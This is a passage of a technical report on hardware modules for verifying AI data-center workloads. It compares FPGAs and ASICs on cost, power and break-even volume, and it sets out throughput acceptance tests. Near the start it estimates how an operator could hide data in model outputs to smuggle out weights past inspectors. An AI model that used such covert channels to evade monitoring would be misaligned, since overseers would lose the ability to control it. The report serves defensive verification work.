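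Cankaya and colleagues estimate how much data an operator could hide within that tolerance. They cite tests by Rinberg and colleagues (2025) on the model Qwen3-30B-A3B, in which less than 0.5 percent of the maximum 17 bits per token remained usable, or about 0.1 bits per token. At that rate, a site with 200,000 accelerators that each produce 2,000 tokens per second could leak 40 megabits per second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days.

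Exact reproduction would close this channel. According to Cankaya and colleagues, many fast inference programs already produce bit-identical outputs when the hardware, kernels and batch size stay the same. They cite 2025 work by Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab on removing the remaining variation. In 2026 the Chinese lab DeepSeek released kernels whose results don't depend on the batch, apparently with little loss of speed. With such kernels, inspectors could treat any mismatch as evidence, provided the operator also records the software versions, the seeds and how it divided the model among accelerators.

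### Checking in the module or replaying later

Reproducing a model's output exactly is much easier on the same type of accelerator than on an FPGA, so in Cankaya and colleagues' design the module only hashes the traffic. Inspectors later pick some of the hashes, and the operator sends the matching prompts and answers to a separate cluster, which reruns the model and compares the hashes. The inspectors see the outcome but not the data. They don't have to trust the accelerators in this cluster, because network taps can control what enters and leaves it.

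The separate cluster can be small. Suppose each hash covers 100 tokens of one answer. Replaying 3,200 hashes then means generating 320,000 tokens, which takes one accelerator 160 seconds at 2,000 tokens per second. If exact reproduction requires rerunning whole batches of 100 requests, the work rises to 16,000 accelerator-seconds, or 33 minutes on a server with eight accelerators. Processing the prompts and the earlier parts of the answers adds time.

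This estimate depends on how the module groups messages. At a busy gateway, 100 consecutive messages may belong to 100 different answers, and the cluster would have to reconstruct all 100 to check one hash. The module can avoid this by keeping an unfinished hash for each open connection. If each answer gains one token every 30 milliseconds, the site in the boundary estimate has about 6 million answers in progress. A SHA-3 state and a partly filled block take up to 335 bytes, so the unfinished hashes need a total of about 2 gigabytes of memory across all the gateways.

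Replay can also expose work that the operator never declared. If enough randomly chosen records are genuine, and all the records together account for nearly all the computing the site could have done, little capacity is left for a secret job. This check requires knowing how many accelerators the site has and how fast they run, so the metering and the replay support each other.

Training needs a different kind of record because it may send almost nothing across the boundary. The random memory snapshots mentioned earlier, which Petrie and Aarne credit to Shavit, can serve as that record. An auditor later receives the full snapshots, the code and the training data, and checks that the code and data explain the change from one snapshot to the next.

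For a Blackwell Ultra with 288 gigabytes of memory, reading a snapshot over PCIe takes at least 2.3 seconds. Hashing it with a bank of cores sized for the 320 Gb/s boundary estimate takes 7.2 seconds. The accelerator has to pause during this time, or the snapshot will mix old and new data. One such pause per hour takes up 0.2 percent of its working time.

Replay happens too late to stop a violation, but a check in the module can trigger an interlock that halts the accelerator within seconds, and the operator's data never has to leave the device. Replay also requires the operator to keep its records for years and the inspectors to maintain working accelerators of the same type for as long. Hashing in the FPGA and replaying elsewhere is still more practical for an agreement that only has to reveal violations afterwards. If the module can read the accelerator's memory, it can add scattered checks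 using fewer than 10,000 LUTs, a small fraction of what rechecking a full SM would take.

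## Pricing the module and its power

The KU15P, the mid-range FPGA that can hash all the traffic at a data center's boundary, costs about $4,000, or less in bulk, according to Cankaya and colleagues. An ASIC for the same job might cost $50 per chip, but designing it would take millions of dollars upfront. The cheaper choice therefore depends mainly on how many modules the parties need and how often the rules change.

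### Why the price gap differs from the area gap

A circuit that takes 35 times the area on an FPGA costs less than 35 times as much to manufacture, because part of a chip's cost doesn't depend on its area. *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* (2025), a proposal for a chip with a language model built into its wiring, gives $4,500 for a 28-nanometer wafer, $8 for packaging a chip and $4 for testing it. A 300-millimeter wafer has an area of about 70,700 square millimeters, so the silicon costs 6.4 cents per square millimeter. A 10-square-millimeter ASIC contains about $0.65 of silicon and costs $12.65 in total. The silicon for an FPGA with 35 times the area costs $22, or $30 per working chip if a quarter of the chips are faulty. With the $30 figure, the FPGA costs $42 in total, 3.3 times as much as the ASIC.

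Yield, however, widens the cost gap. A larger chip is more likely to contain a defect, so the cost of a working chip rises faster than its area. In the example, the FPGA's silicon alone costs 46 times as much as the ASIC's.

Connection pads can remove the area gap between an FPGA and an ASIC. *CATCH* (Graening, Talukdar and colleagues, 2025), a tool for estimating chip costs, sets the area of a single chip to whichever is larger, the space for the logic plus the input and output circuits or the space for the connection pads. Suppose the pads need 40 square millimeters and the input and output circuits need 4. An ASIC with 1 square millimeter of logic and an FPGA with 35 would then both measure 40 square millimeters. Kuon and Rose point out that the package can be a large part of the total cost of a small chip.

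An FPGA's price also covers much more than manufacturing. *Moonwalk* (Khazraee, Zhang and colleagues, 2017), a study of what it costs to develop ASICs for data centers, gives $11,100 for a wafer made with the 16-nanometer process, which the KU15P uses. At that price, even an 800-square-millimeter chip, close to the largest a factory can print in one piece, would need only about $250 of silicon per working chip if half the chips failed. Most of the $4,000 must therefore pay for things other than silicon, such as the manufacturer's design work, software, sales and profit. It also pays for testing, which EDACafe's *Economics of ASICs* calls a hidden cost of FPGAs.

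Prices can change without any change in the silicon. AMD raised the price of the Kintex UltraScale+ family, which includes the KU15P, by 10 percent in December 2024, according to Microchip USA's *AMD & Intel Prices Rise*. A buyer should calculate cost from quoted prices and leave out the area gap.

### The break-even volume

An ASIC's cost per module is its unit cost plus a share of its one-time cost, usually called the non-recurring engineering (NRE) cost. *Mozart* (2025), a framework for designing families of ASICs, writes this as unit cost + NRE ÷ volume. Setting it equal to the FPGA's price gives the break-even volume:

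volume = ASIC one-time cost ÷ (FPGA unit cost − ASIC unit cost)

The one-time cost should include only what the ASIC costs beyond the FPGA version, since both need software and tested logic. These shared costs can be large. In an example from the University of Cambridge's *ASIC Costs*, software engineers account for $4 million of roughly $8 million in one-time costs for a 45-nanometer chip.

Khazraee and colleagues estimate that developing a chip on an older 28-nanometer process costs $2.8 million for a Bitcoin mining chip, which does little except SHA-256 hashing, and $5.0 million for a video chip with fast memory connections. These are 2016 prices and include labor, design software, licensed circuits, packaging design and masks (the stencils used to print the chip). A verification module also needs fast connections, so $5 million is the better guide.

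*Chiplet Cloud* (2023) extends the same cost model to 7 nanometers, an advanced process, and estimates about $35 million for an AI accelerator. A module would be simpler and might cost less, but not by an order of magnitude. SemiAnalysis' *The Dark Side of the Semiconductor* puts the masks alone at more than $10 million.

Masks' share of the cost depends on the chip. Electronic Design's *The Economics of ASICs* calls masks a relatively small part of the total, but they make up 82 percent of the cost of Khazraee and colleagues' 28-nanometer Bitcoin chip and 45 percent of the video chip's. The Bitcoin chip repeats one small circuit hundreds of times, so it needs little engineering.

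The ASIC's unit cost has little effect on the break-even volume. The silicon for a 50-square-millimeter chip would cost about $5 at 28 nanometers. Tom's Hardware's *Firm predicts it will cost $28 billion to build a 2nm fab* gives a price of $20,000 per wafer for a 3-nanometer process, and at that price the same area would cost only $14. The calculations below use $50 per ASIC, which leaves room for faulty chips and a better package. Assuming $200 instead would raise the break-even volume by only 4 percent.

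- At 28 nanometers: $5 million ÷ ($4,000 − $50) = about 1,270 modules
- At 7 nanometers: $35 million ÷ ($4,000 − $50) = about 8,860 modules

The table shows the cost per module for three fleet sizes.

| Fleet | FPGA | 28-nanometer ASIC | 7-nanometer ASIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $4,000 | $50,050 | $350,050 |
| 10,000 | $4,000 | $550 | $3,550 |
| 1 million | $4,000 | $55 | $85 |

A buyer of a million FPGAs would pay far less than $4,000 each. At $1,000 each, the break-even volume rises to about 5,300 modules for the older process and 36,800 for the newer one. The FPGA is still much cheaper for 100 modules and much more expensive for a million, but for 10,000 the ASIC is now cheaper only on the older process.

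There is little reason to build the module's chip on the newest processes. Tom's Hardware's *Firm Estimates a 2nm Chip Now Costs $725 Million to Design* reports an estimate by the consultancy IBS for a fairly large chip. At that design cost, an ASIC would become cheaper than FPGAs only above about 184,000 modules, even if each FPGA cost $4,000.

### What each redesign adds

So far the calculation assumes that the first ASIC stays in use for good. But the parties might change the rules, or an attacker might find a flaw in the logic. With an FPGA, the parties approve a new bitstream and load it. With an ASIC, they need a new chip and have to replace the old one in every module. If the parties go through n versions of the ASIC, counting the first, the formula becomes:

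volume = n × one-time cost ÷ (FPGA unit cost − n × ASIC unit cost)

| Redesigns | Break-even, 28 nanometers | Break-even, 7 nanometers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,270 | 8,860 |
| 1 | 2,560 | 17,900 |
| 2 | 3,900 | 27,300 |
| 5 | 8,110 | 56,800 |

These figures assume that each redesign costs as much as the first design. A small correction might need little more than a new set of masks. Electronic Design's 2018 figure for a 28-nanometer set is $1.5 million, so one such correction would raise the break-even volume from 1,270 to about 1,670. At 7 nanometers, with masks at $10 million, one correction would raise the volume from 8,860 to about 11,500.

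For a fleet of 10,000 modules, a 28-nanometer ASIC stays cheaper than the FPGA through six full redesigns, but a 7-nanometer ASIC is no longer cheaper after one. For a million modules, no plausible number of redesigns makes the FPGA cheaper. The table excludes the labor of opening sealed enclosures and having inspectors approve the new hardware, which could easily cost more than a $50 chip.

The time it takes to design an ASIC can matter more than the money it saves at high volume. Microsoft has put FPGAs in the network cards of more than a million servers, far more than any break-even volume above. *Azure Accelerated Networking* (Firestone, Putnam and colleagues, 2018) explains that Microsoft's network rules changed every few weeks or months, while a new ASIC took one to two years from specification to finished chip. Since servers stay in use for about five years, the designers of an ASIC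 would have had to predict Microsoft's needs up to seven years ahead. A summary of the paper, also titled *Azure accelerated networking* (acolyer, 2018), notes that buying in bulk also kept the price of the FPGAs low.

The comparison applies to only part of a verification module. A hash function can stay the same for decades, so a fixed hashing circuit is unlikely to need a redesign. The rules for metering and workload checks will probably change as AI development does, so they are closer to Microsoft's case.

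### A gateway at the boundary

One $4,000 FPGA for a site with 100,000 accelerators costs 4 cents per accelerator. This covers only the hashing chip, and a working installation needs more than the chip.

The boundary estimate was five 100-gigabit links. An interlock on five links needs 40 fast transceivers and the KU15P has at most 32, so the site needs at least two FPGAs. With one gateway for every 4,000 accelerators, it needs 25 gateways. In the design by Cankaya and colleagues, each gateway has separate processors for rewriting packet headers, hashing, and controlling when the hashes leave. If each processor is a KU15P and has a spare, the site needs 150 FPGAs, which cost $600,000, or $6 per accelerator.

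The gateways also need memory, circuit boards and optical parts. Cankaya and colleagues don't price these separately, but they expect all the parts for a demonstration device to cost less than the engineers' time. If the other parts cost as much as the FPGAs, the total is $12 per accelerator. The hard drives for storing a year of outgoing traffic would cost far more, about €225 per accelerator by their estimate.

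An ASIC costs less than an FPGA only if the agreement covers many sites. At 150 chips per site, it would take nine sites to pass even the lower break-even volume of 1,270 chips.

### One module per accelerator

With one FPGA per accelerator, the same site would spend $400 million on FPGAs. Petrie and Aarne consider 1 to 2 percent ordinarily acceptable. They roughly guess that AI developers would accept 5 percent if regulations required the module and 20 percent if it had high-level support. Their design goal refers to the cost of the whole data center, so the right comparison is with the price of an accelerator plus its share of the servers, network and building.

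Large buyers negotiate accelerator prices in private, so the table's second column shows how much the operator would have to spend per accelerator for a $4,000 FPGA to stay within each limit. The third shows how much a complete module could cost within each limit if the operator spends $50,000 per accelerator, a round number chosen for illustration.

| Limit on added cost | Spending per accelerator at which $4,000 fits | Module budget at $50,000 per accelerator |
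|---|---|---|
| 1% | $400,000 | $500 |
| 2% | $200,000 | $1,000 |
| 5% | $80,000 | $2,500 |
| 20% | $20,000 | $10,000 |

At $50,000, the FPGA alone adds 8 percent. If the board, memory and optics together cost another $50,000, the module adds 16 percent, which is acceptable only with high-level support.

The KU15P has enough transceivers for an interlock on a 400 Gb/s network port but not on an 800 Gb/s one. Many current accelerators would therefore need a higher-end FPGA, which would presumably cost more.

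Sharing a $4,000 FPGA among the eight accelerators in a server reduces the cost to $500 per accelerator, or 1 percent in the example. But the FPGA then has to handle the traffic of all eight or sample it, so sharing works best for metering, signing and spot checks.

A 28-nanometer ASIC would cost $100 per module for a fleet of 100,000, including its share of the one-time cost. That leaves $400 of a 1 percent budget for the rest of the module. Using an FPGA instead, so that both sides can read and update the chip's logic, would cost about $3,900 more per accelerator. At the boundary, the same benefit costs only a few dollars per accelerator.

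### Estimating the power

Until a design is far enough along for the manufacturer's power estimator, Bitcoin mining chips offer a rough starting point for hashing.

Khazraee and colleagues model a server full of 16-nanometer mining chips that draws 0.221 watts for every billion hashing attempts per second. Each attempt processes roughly two 512-bit blocks, so a billion per second corresponds to 1,024 Gb/s of data. To save power, the chips run at 0.424 volts, about half the usual 0.8 volts. Dynamic power rises with the square of the voltage, so at 0.8 volts the same hashing rate would take about 0.79 watts.

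An ordinary ASIC could therefore hash the 410 Gb/s in Cankaya and colleagues' example with about 0.3 watts. An FPGA would need 4.4 watts, based on the general power gap of 14 times. One module on a 400 Gb/s port hashes 400 Gb/s in each direction, so its hashing would take 0.6 watts on an ASIC or 8.6 watts on an FPGA.

These estimates could easily be off by a factor of two or three. The module would probably use SHA-3 instead of SHA-256, and miners can skip work that stays the same from one attempt to the next. The ratio of 14 also comes from 90-nanometer chips.

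The transceivers, memory, optics and leakage may well draw more than the hashing. Fifty watts is a reasonable allowance for a complete KU15P module until the manufacturer's estimator gives a better number. For comparison, the eight-H100 server mentioned earlier peaked at 8.4 kilowatts, or 1,050 watts per accelerator.

At the boundary, 150 FPGAs at 50 watts each draw 7.5 kilowatts, or 0.075 watts per accelerator, which is 0.007 percent of its power. With one module per accelerator, hashing alone adds 0.8 percent and the complete module adds 4.8 percent. Across the whole site, the complete modules draw 5 megawatts, enough to run about 4,800 more accelerators. If the electricity supply limits the size of the site, the operator may care more about losing those accelerators than about the electricity bill.

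An ASIC would cut the module's power by less than the factor of 14, because that factor applies to soft logic and the transceivers are already hard blocks on the FPGA. If all 50 watts shrank by that factor, the module would draw 3.6 watts, or 0.3 percent of the accelerator's power. If only the hashing shrank, it would draw 42 watts, or 4 percent. The true figure lies between the two, and is likely to be near the upper end for a module with many fast links.

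At the boundary, the ASIC's power saving hardly changes the break-even volume. The ASIC draws eight watts less than the FPGA, which saves 70 kilowatt-hours a year, or $7 at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Over five years, that is $35 in electricity, compared with $3,950 saved on the purchase price.

### What carbon accounting adds

Sudarshan and colleagues find a similar trade-off with GreenFPGA, their tool for estimating carbon emissions over a chip's lifetime. Each new application needs a new ASIC, while the same FPGA can be reconfigured. In the 2026 version, the FPGA's estimated carbon footprint is 164 percent larger than the ASIC's for one application but 46 percent smaller for five.

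If each application has a footprint of 1 on an ASIC, the FPGA's total footprint is 2.64 for one application and 0.54 × 5 = 2.70 for five. The four extra applications add only 0.06, so nearly all of the FPGA's footprint in this example comes from making the chip. These totals imply that the FPGA's footprint falls below the ASIC total at the third application, though the paper's plot puts the crossover at slightly more than three.

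An application in this model is comparable to a new version of the module's ASIC, since both require new chips. The result supports the idea that frequent changes favor an FPGA. But a verification module runs continuously, so electricity would make up a larger share of its footprint, and the crossover could come later.

The carbon crossover can't be used in place of the price crossover. Emissions from making a chip depend largely on its area and process, while most of an FPGA's price covers things other than silicon. An ASIC's price also depends heavily on volume. At $4,000 per FPGA, the FPGA becomes cheaper than a 28-nanometer ASIC at the eighth version for 10,000 modules, but not until the 73rd for a million. Dangi and colleagues also note that transistors have become exponentially cheaper over time, while the emissions from making each square millimeter of chip have risen.

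### Options between an FPGA and a full ASIC

A **structured ASIC** is built on a wafer whose transistors the factory has already made. The customer designs only the upper layers that connect them, so customers can share most of the masks. EDACafe lists three or four custom masks for a gate array, an older chip of this kind, and 15 or more for a standard-cell ASIC. Reed (2016), writing for the chip supplier Tekmos, says manufacture takes three to four weeks instead of four months.

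Gate arrays are moderately larger and slower than standard-cell designs. Kuon and Rose cite work in which the standard-cell designs were 33 to 62 percent smaller and 9 to 13 percent faster.

*On-Board Vision Processing For Small UAVs* (2015) compares costs for a chip with a million gates on a 130-nanometer process. An FPGA costs $165,000 to develop and up to $1,000 per chip, a structured ASIC costs $500,000 and up to $150 per chip, and a standard-cell ASIC costs $5.5 million and $30 per chip. At the upper prices, the structured ASIC becomes cheaper than the FPGA above about 400 chips, and the standard-cell ASIC becomes the cheapest above about 42,000. The paper also lists a unit cost of $55,000 for a standard-cell chip in an order of 1,000. This is probably a misprint for $5,500, which is the development cost divided by 1,000.

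These prices are too old to budget from, but they suggest that a structured ASIC suits fleets of a few thousand. The ready-made wafer is likely to limit what a verification module can do. One that Reed describes has 256 pins and a single fast transceiver block, which could be enough for signing or metering but not for hashing several 100-gigabit links. A structured ASIC also can't be reprogrammed after manufacture, so a change in the rules still means replacing chips.

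A **programmable block inside an ASIC** keeps part of the logic changeable after manufacture. Kuon and Rose suggest using their ratios to estimate the overhead of such a block. If an ASIC has 10 square millimeters of logic and the designer makes 5 percent of it programmable, their area ratio of 35 expands that part from 0.5 to 17.5 square millimeters and the total to 27. At Khazraee and colleagues' 28-nanometer wafer price, the extra silicon costs less than $2. Even with an area ratio of 88, the highest in the studies Kuon and Rose review, it would cost less than $5.

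The designer still pays the ASIC's full one-time cost, probably with a license fee for the programmable block, and waits one to two years for the first chips. The parties can then update the rules with a new bitstream, but only if the new logic fits in the block. If the module is part of the accelerator chip, the wait could be longer. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that adding changes to all leading accelerator designs would take one to four years.

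With a **fixed hash chip beside a small FPGA**, the ASIC does the stable, high-volume work and the FPGA handles everything that might change. Mining already uses this arrangement. Khazraee and colleagues note that ASIC servers typically use an FPGA or a small processor to pass work to the ASICs. A 28-nanometer hash chip would cost about $3.4 million to develop, based on their figure of $2.8 million for the Bitcoin chip plus about $0.6 million to license a fast interface.

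A possible partner is the Spartan UltraScale+ SU200P, which AMD (2026) announced for volume production in July 2026. It has built-in security features that support post-quantum cryptography, and its 218,000 logic cells, or roughly 100,000 LUTs, are enough for metering, record-keeping and a 10 Gb/s core to recheck the hash chip. The fast links would have to end at the hash chip.

If we assume the small FPGA costs $200, the pair costs $250 per module plus the one-time cost. The next table compares the total with that of a full 28-nanometer ASIC.

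| Fleet | Hash chip and small FPGA | Full ASIC, no redesign | Full ASIC, one redesign | Full ASIC, four redesigns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $5.9 million | $5.5 million | $11 million | $27.5 million |
| 1 million | $253 million | $55 million | $110 million | $275 million |

For 10,000 modules, the pair costs only slightly more than a full ASIC that never changes, and it becomes cheaper if the full ASIC has to be redesigned even once. For a million modules, the total cost of the small FPGAs keeps the full ASIC cheaper until its fourth redesign. The parties might still prefer the pair, because it lets them change a rule in days instead of waiting one to two years for new chips.

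The FPGA's advantage in delivery time is currently smaller than usual. Fusion Worldwide's *The FPGA Cliff* reports waits of 40 to more than 52 weeks in 2026 for AMD's UltraScale and Versal families, and Sourceability's *AI chip demand is contributing to ongoing FPGA shortage* attributes the shortage to demand from data centers. Both companies distribute chips and benefit when buyers order early, but their figures agree. Engineers can write and test the logic on development boards while they wait for FPGAs, whereas an ASIC's logic has to be finished before manufacturing begins. Parties that expect to need modules at short notice should buy the FPGAs in advance, since they can decide later what the chips will do.

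## Testing whether a module keeps pace

Most throughput figures for verification modules are calculations or tests of a single component. Commercial claims also need checking. For example, Altera lists a design that records 100-gigabit Ethernet "without any loss", but an inspector would want to know the packet sizes, the duration, and what else was running on the chip.

*Benchmarking Methodology for Network Interconnect Devices* (Bradner and McQuaid, 1999), better known as RFC 2544, describes the usual test method for network equipment. A tester sends packets through the device and counts those that come out. The throughput is the highest rate at which every packet comes out. Trials should last at least 60 seconds, and the device has to keep the same configuration for all the tests, so a manufacturer can't enlarge the buffers for one test and shrink them for the next.

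These tests belong in a laboratory. Bradner, Dubray and colleagues (2012), in *Applicability Statement for RFC 2544*, warn against running them on a live network because the tests deliberately overload equipment.

### Counting hashed packets

The standard test counts forwarded packets, so an interlock that forwards every packet but hashes only half of them would pass. The count doesn't apply to a tap, which forwards nothing. The inspector therefore has to count hashed packets as well. The tester can calculate the expected hashes in advance from the packets it will send, then compare them with the module's signed records. If one hash covers 100 packets, a single missing packet changes it, and the mismatch doesn't show how many are missing, so the module should also report how many packets it received, forwarded and hashed.

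The test equipment has to be fast enough too. Amodo Design's *Network Traffic Hashing* describes tests on a 400 Gb/s link in which the first traffic generator produced only about 35 Gb/s of the smallest packets. A trial run with a plain cable in place of the module would reveal such a shortfall and show whether the cable loses packets.

Some testers accept a small loss. *Multiple Loss Ratio Search* (Konstantynowicz and Polak, 2026) describes a method that allows for this, partly because software on ordinary processors drops packets irregularly. The method is designed for such software rather than for FPGAs, and it doesn't replace RFC 2544. A verification module should lose nothing in these tests. A network can resend a dropped packet, but a packet that reaches the customer without being hashed leaves a permanent gap in the record.

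### Line rate and packet sizes

The first test runs the link at the claimed rate in both directions at once. A module can pass in each direction separately and still fail this test if both directions share the same hash cores or memory.

The inspector then repeats the test with different packet sizes. A 100-gigabit link carries up to 148.8 million 64-byte packets per second, but only 8.1 million packets of 1,518 bytes. Morton (2021) explains in *Updates for the Back-to-Back Frame Benchmark in RFC 2544* that the smallest packets test how fast a device processes headers and the largest test how fast it processes bits. At 100 Gb/s, an FPGA running at 400 MHz has 2.7 clock cycles for each 64-byte packet. At 800 Gb/s, about three 64-byte packets arrive in every cycle.

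Bradner and McQuaid recommend testing seven packet sizes from 64 to 1,518 bytes. For a verification module, the inspector should add 9,018-byte packets, which are common in AI data centers. If the module hashes each packet separately, the inspector should also test packets with 135 and 136 bytes of content, because SHA3-256 needs a second block at 136 bytes.

The number of connections can also affect whether a module keeps pace. Amodo Design had to vary the packets' addresses, because otherwise all the traffic would have gone to one processor core. An FPGA that assigns each connection to one hash core has the same weakness, so the inspector should test both a single connection that fills the link and many small ones.

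### Bursts and latency

A module designed for average traffic relies on its buffer when packets arrive faster than it can process them. The tester measures the buffer by sending longer and longer bursts until the module loses a packet.

The longest burst without loss overstates the size of the buffer, because the module is emptying it while the burst arrives. Morton corrects for this:

buffer time = burst time × (1 − module's throughput ÷ link's maximum rate)

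Suppose a module can process 100 million 64-byte packets per second on a 100-gigabit link, and the longest burst it can take without losing packets is one million packets. The burst lasts 6.7 milliseconds, and the module processes about 672,000 packets in that time. The buffer therefore holds about 328,000 packets, or 2.2 milliseconds of traffic. If the module stops processing for 3 milliseconds during a burst, it will lose packets.

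The burst test is meaningful only for packet sizes at which the module can't sustain the full line rate. Morton describes large-packet tests that implied 30 seconds of buffering, which was clearly wrong.

Bradner and McQuaid measure latency by running the device at its full throughput for two minutes and timing one marked packet, then averaging at least 20 such measurements. In an interlock between accelerators, one late packet can hold up a whole group of accelerators, so the inspector should time as many packets as the tester allows and compare the slowest, rather than the average, with the limit (0.75 microseconds in the earlier example).

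### All functions at once

The inspector should repeat these tests while the module hashes, signs, meters and checks workloads at the highest rates the agreement allows. Bradner and McQuaid add one management query per second to the traffic to see whether answering the queries slows the device. The inspector can do the equivalent for a verification module by requesting records during the test.

A module can run slower than the advertised speed of its components. NVIDIA advertises authenticated encryption at 400 Gb/s for its BlueField-3 network processor. Amodo Design tried to use the processor's encryption engine for hashing and got only 162 Gb/s, because each packet had to travel from memory to the engine and back. An FPGA module that stores packets in external memory could be slowed in the same way.

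### Timing on a crowded chip

A hash core that runs at 375 MHz by itself may run slower on a nearly full FPGA, because some cores end up far from the transceivers and some signals have to take longer routes around crowded wiring.

The software's timing report shows whether every signal arrives in time. Its main figure is the setup slack, the time left over on a path before the next clock tick. Negative slack means the signal may arrive too late. At 375 MHz, a cycle lasts 2.67 nanoseconds. If the slowest path has a slack of −0.4 nanoseconds, the cycle must last 3.07 nanoseconds, which limits the clock to 326 MHz. Twelve cores that should hash 408 Gb/s would then hash about 355 Gb/s.

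The report also gives the hold slack, which shows whether a signal stays unchanged long enough after the clock tick. If the hold slack is negative, slowing the clock doesn't help, and the designer has to change the layout.

An inspector can check a claimed clock speed by adding up the delays on the slowest path. In *Practical Timing Closure*, Darvishi lists delays of 0.45 nanoseconds for the register, 1.28 for the logic and 0.62 for the wiring. They add up to 2.35 nanoseconds, which matches the reported 425 MHz. But the signal has to arrive 0.18 nanoseconds before the next clock tick. Including this setup time gives 2.53 nanoseconds, or 395 MHz. Darvishi included the setup time for the ASIC, so leaving it out for the FPGA was probably a mistake. The test circuit also used only 19 percent of the FPGA's LUTs, so its speed is weak evidence of how fast a crowded chip would run.

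The inspector should also ask for the list of paths the designer told the software to ignore. A designer can have good reasons to exclude a path, for example when it connects two independent clocks through a circuit built for that purpose. But if the designer excludes a path by mistake, that path can fail without appearing in the report.

The timing report has to be for the slowest speed grade the parties might install. In Kuon and Rose's measurements, circuits on the slowest grade took about 35 percent longer than on the fastest, so a design that runs at 400 MHz on the fastest might reach only 296 MHz on the slowest. The timing report should also cover the full permitted range of temperature and voltage. The inspector should then repeat the traffic tests on a slowest-grade chip at the highest permitted temperature, since the operator controls the cooling.

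A module with negative slack can still pass a traffic test at room temperature, because most chips are faster than the worst case assumed in the timing report. It should fail the inspection anyway, since another chip of the same grade, or the same chip when hot, might produce wrong hashes.

### Long runs and power cuts

A 60-second trial is too short to find rare faults. It has a 0.07 percent chance of catching a fault that occurs once a day on average, while a three-day run has a 95 percent chance. A long run can also expose counters that are too small. With the smallest packets at 100 Gb/s, a 32-bit packet counter overflows after 29 seconds.

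Bradner and McQuaid also cut the power for 10 seconds and measure how long the device takes to recover. An FPGA normally has to reload its configuration before it can work again. An interlock should block all traffic until it can hash again. A tap can't block traffic, so its next signed record should show how long it was off.

### Acceptance table

| Test | Threshold | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
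| Line rate in both directions, 60 seconds | No packets dropped or unhashed at the claimed rate | Passes in each direction alone but not in both together |
| Packet sizes from 64 to 9,018 bytes | Same result at every size, with one connection and with many | Loses small packets, or loses packets when one connection fills the link |
| Bursts, if the module can't sustain line rate at every size | Handles the longest burst the agreement allows without loss | Loses packets near the end of a burst |
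| Latency | Slowest packet within the limit: 0.75 microseconds between accelerators in the earlier example, 10 milliseconds at the boundary | Average within the limit but some packets above it |
| All functions together | Same results as above | Packet loss starts when the module signs or sends records |
| Timing report for the slowest grade | No negative setup or hold slack, and a reason for every excluded path | Negative slack, or unexplained exclusions |
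| Highest permitted temperature, slowest grade | Same results as at room temperature | Wrong hashes or lost packets as the chip heats up |
| Three-day run | No packets dropped or unhashed, and the tester's and module's counts agree | Counts drift apart or a counter restarts |
| Ten-second power cut | Interlock passes nothing unhashed; tap records the gap | Packets pass before hashing resumes, or the gap is missing from the record |
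| New configuration | Passes all the tests above | Only an earlier version has passed |

### What each kind of evidence shows

A designer usually has performance figures long before there is a module to test, and the strength of that evidence depends on how complete the design is.

| Evidence | What it shows | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | The logic gives correct results for the tested inputs | The circuit may be too slow or too large |
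| Synthesis estimate | Approximate area, and clock speed with estimated wiring | The real wiring may be slower |
| Placed-and-routed result | Area and clock speed of one finished layout | Memory or network links may limit throughput |
| Board measurement | Throughput, loss and latency on real hardware | Other traffic, temperatures or chips may give worse results |
| Field trial | Reliability under real traffic over a long period | Rare faults and untried attacks may remain |

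Dehghanchaleshtori and colleagues took their packet authenticator through most of these stages. They calculated the correct hashes in software and checked the simulated circuit's output against them. Once the layout met its timing requirements, they loaded it onto an FPGA and repeated the same tests. A full simulation took less than 10 minutes, while building the hardware version took about 5 hours. They warn that a design that works in simulation can still fail because the wiring is too congested.

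The FPGA taps at stock exchanges have passed the last stage, but only for copying and timestamping packets.

### How far the boundary gateway has come

The complete gateway proposed by Cankaya and colleagues is still at the first stage. Their Python simulation ran at about 39 Mb/s, roughly 8,200 times slower than the boundary estimate of 320 Gb/s. Python is slow, so this result doesn't show whether the hardware would keep pace.

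The precedents Cankaya and colleagues cite are stronger evidence for the individual parts. One earlier device rewrote packet headers at 100 Gb/s and could track 200,000 connections. The site in their estimate has about 6 million answers in progress, or 240,000 for each of 25 gateways. If every answer uses its own connection, each gateway would need slightly more capacity than the earlier device demonstrated, although Cankaya and colleagues expect that capacity to be more than enough.

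They suggest starting with a demonstration on a single AI server, which they consider representative of larger sites. This would test the protocol well, but not the speed. Under their assumptions, a server with eight accelerators sends only about 26 Mb/s of text, which even the Python simulation could handle. A useful speed test also needs a traffic generator that can fill the link.

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a hardware test of the complete gateway. Amodo Design ran the closest test of its hashing, using a 32-core server instead of an FPGA. Most of the methods they tried could hash prepared data in memory at over 400 Gb/s, even in 64-byte pieces. With live traffic on a 400-gigabit link, none of the methods kept pace at 512 bytes or below, although most did at 1,500 bytes.

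The methods that kept pace with 1,500-byte packets need a secret key, so anyone who relies on the record has to trust whoever holds the key. BLAKE3, the only tested method that works without a key, kept pace only with 9,000-byte packets. Amodo Design expects some verification plans to need an FPGA or ASIC, and lists an FPGA prototype as future work.

Other work is at an earlier stage. *Fides*, an open-source project, implements hashing, signing and spot checks in software, using simulated workloads. Its documentation cites a progress review by Amodo Design in which only four of 17 engineering tasks for this kind of verification were active. Work on new types of network taps had not started.

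The October 2026 packet authenticator is the best evidence that an FPGA can hash at 100 Gb/s on a live link, but it hashes only packet headers. No one has tested a full gateway, so any throughput figure for one is still an estimate.

### Retesting after a change

A new bitstream can change the module's timing, area and power, even if the rules change only slightly. The software may place the whole design differently, and placement alone can change the top speed, as it did in the 30 runs of one processor design described in the first section. A pass therefore applies only to the bitstream that the inspector tested. If the owner switches between several layouts to guard against sabotage, each layout has to pass separately.

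Designers can avoid some retests by storing limits, approved keys and similar settings in memory instead of building them into the circuit, because changing a setting then leaves the circuit's timing unchanged. The inspector still has to test the most demanding settings the agreement allows, since a higher sampling rate, for example, gives the same circuit more work.

A full retest would take about a week. The three-day run is the longest part, and latency tests at eight packet sizes take over five hours. Repeating the tests at high temperature adds another day or so. Inspectors can run all these tests on a few spare modules while the installed ones keep running the old bitstream. Once the new bitstream passes, each installed module needs only a check that it has loaded the right one and a short test with ordinary traffic.
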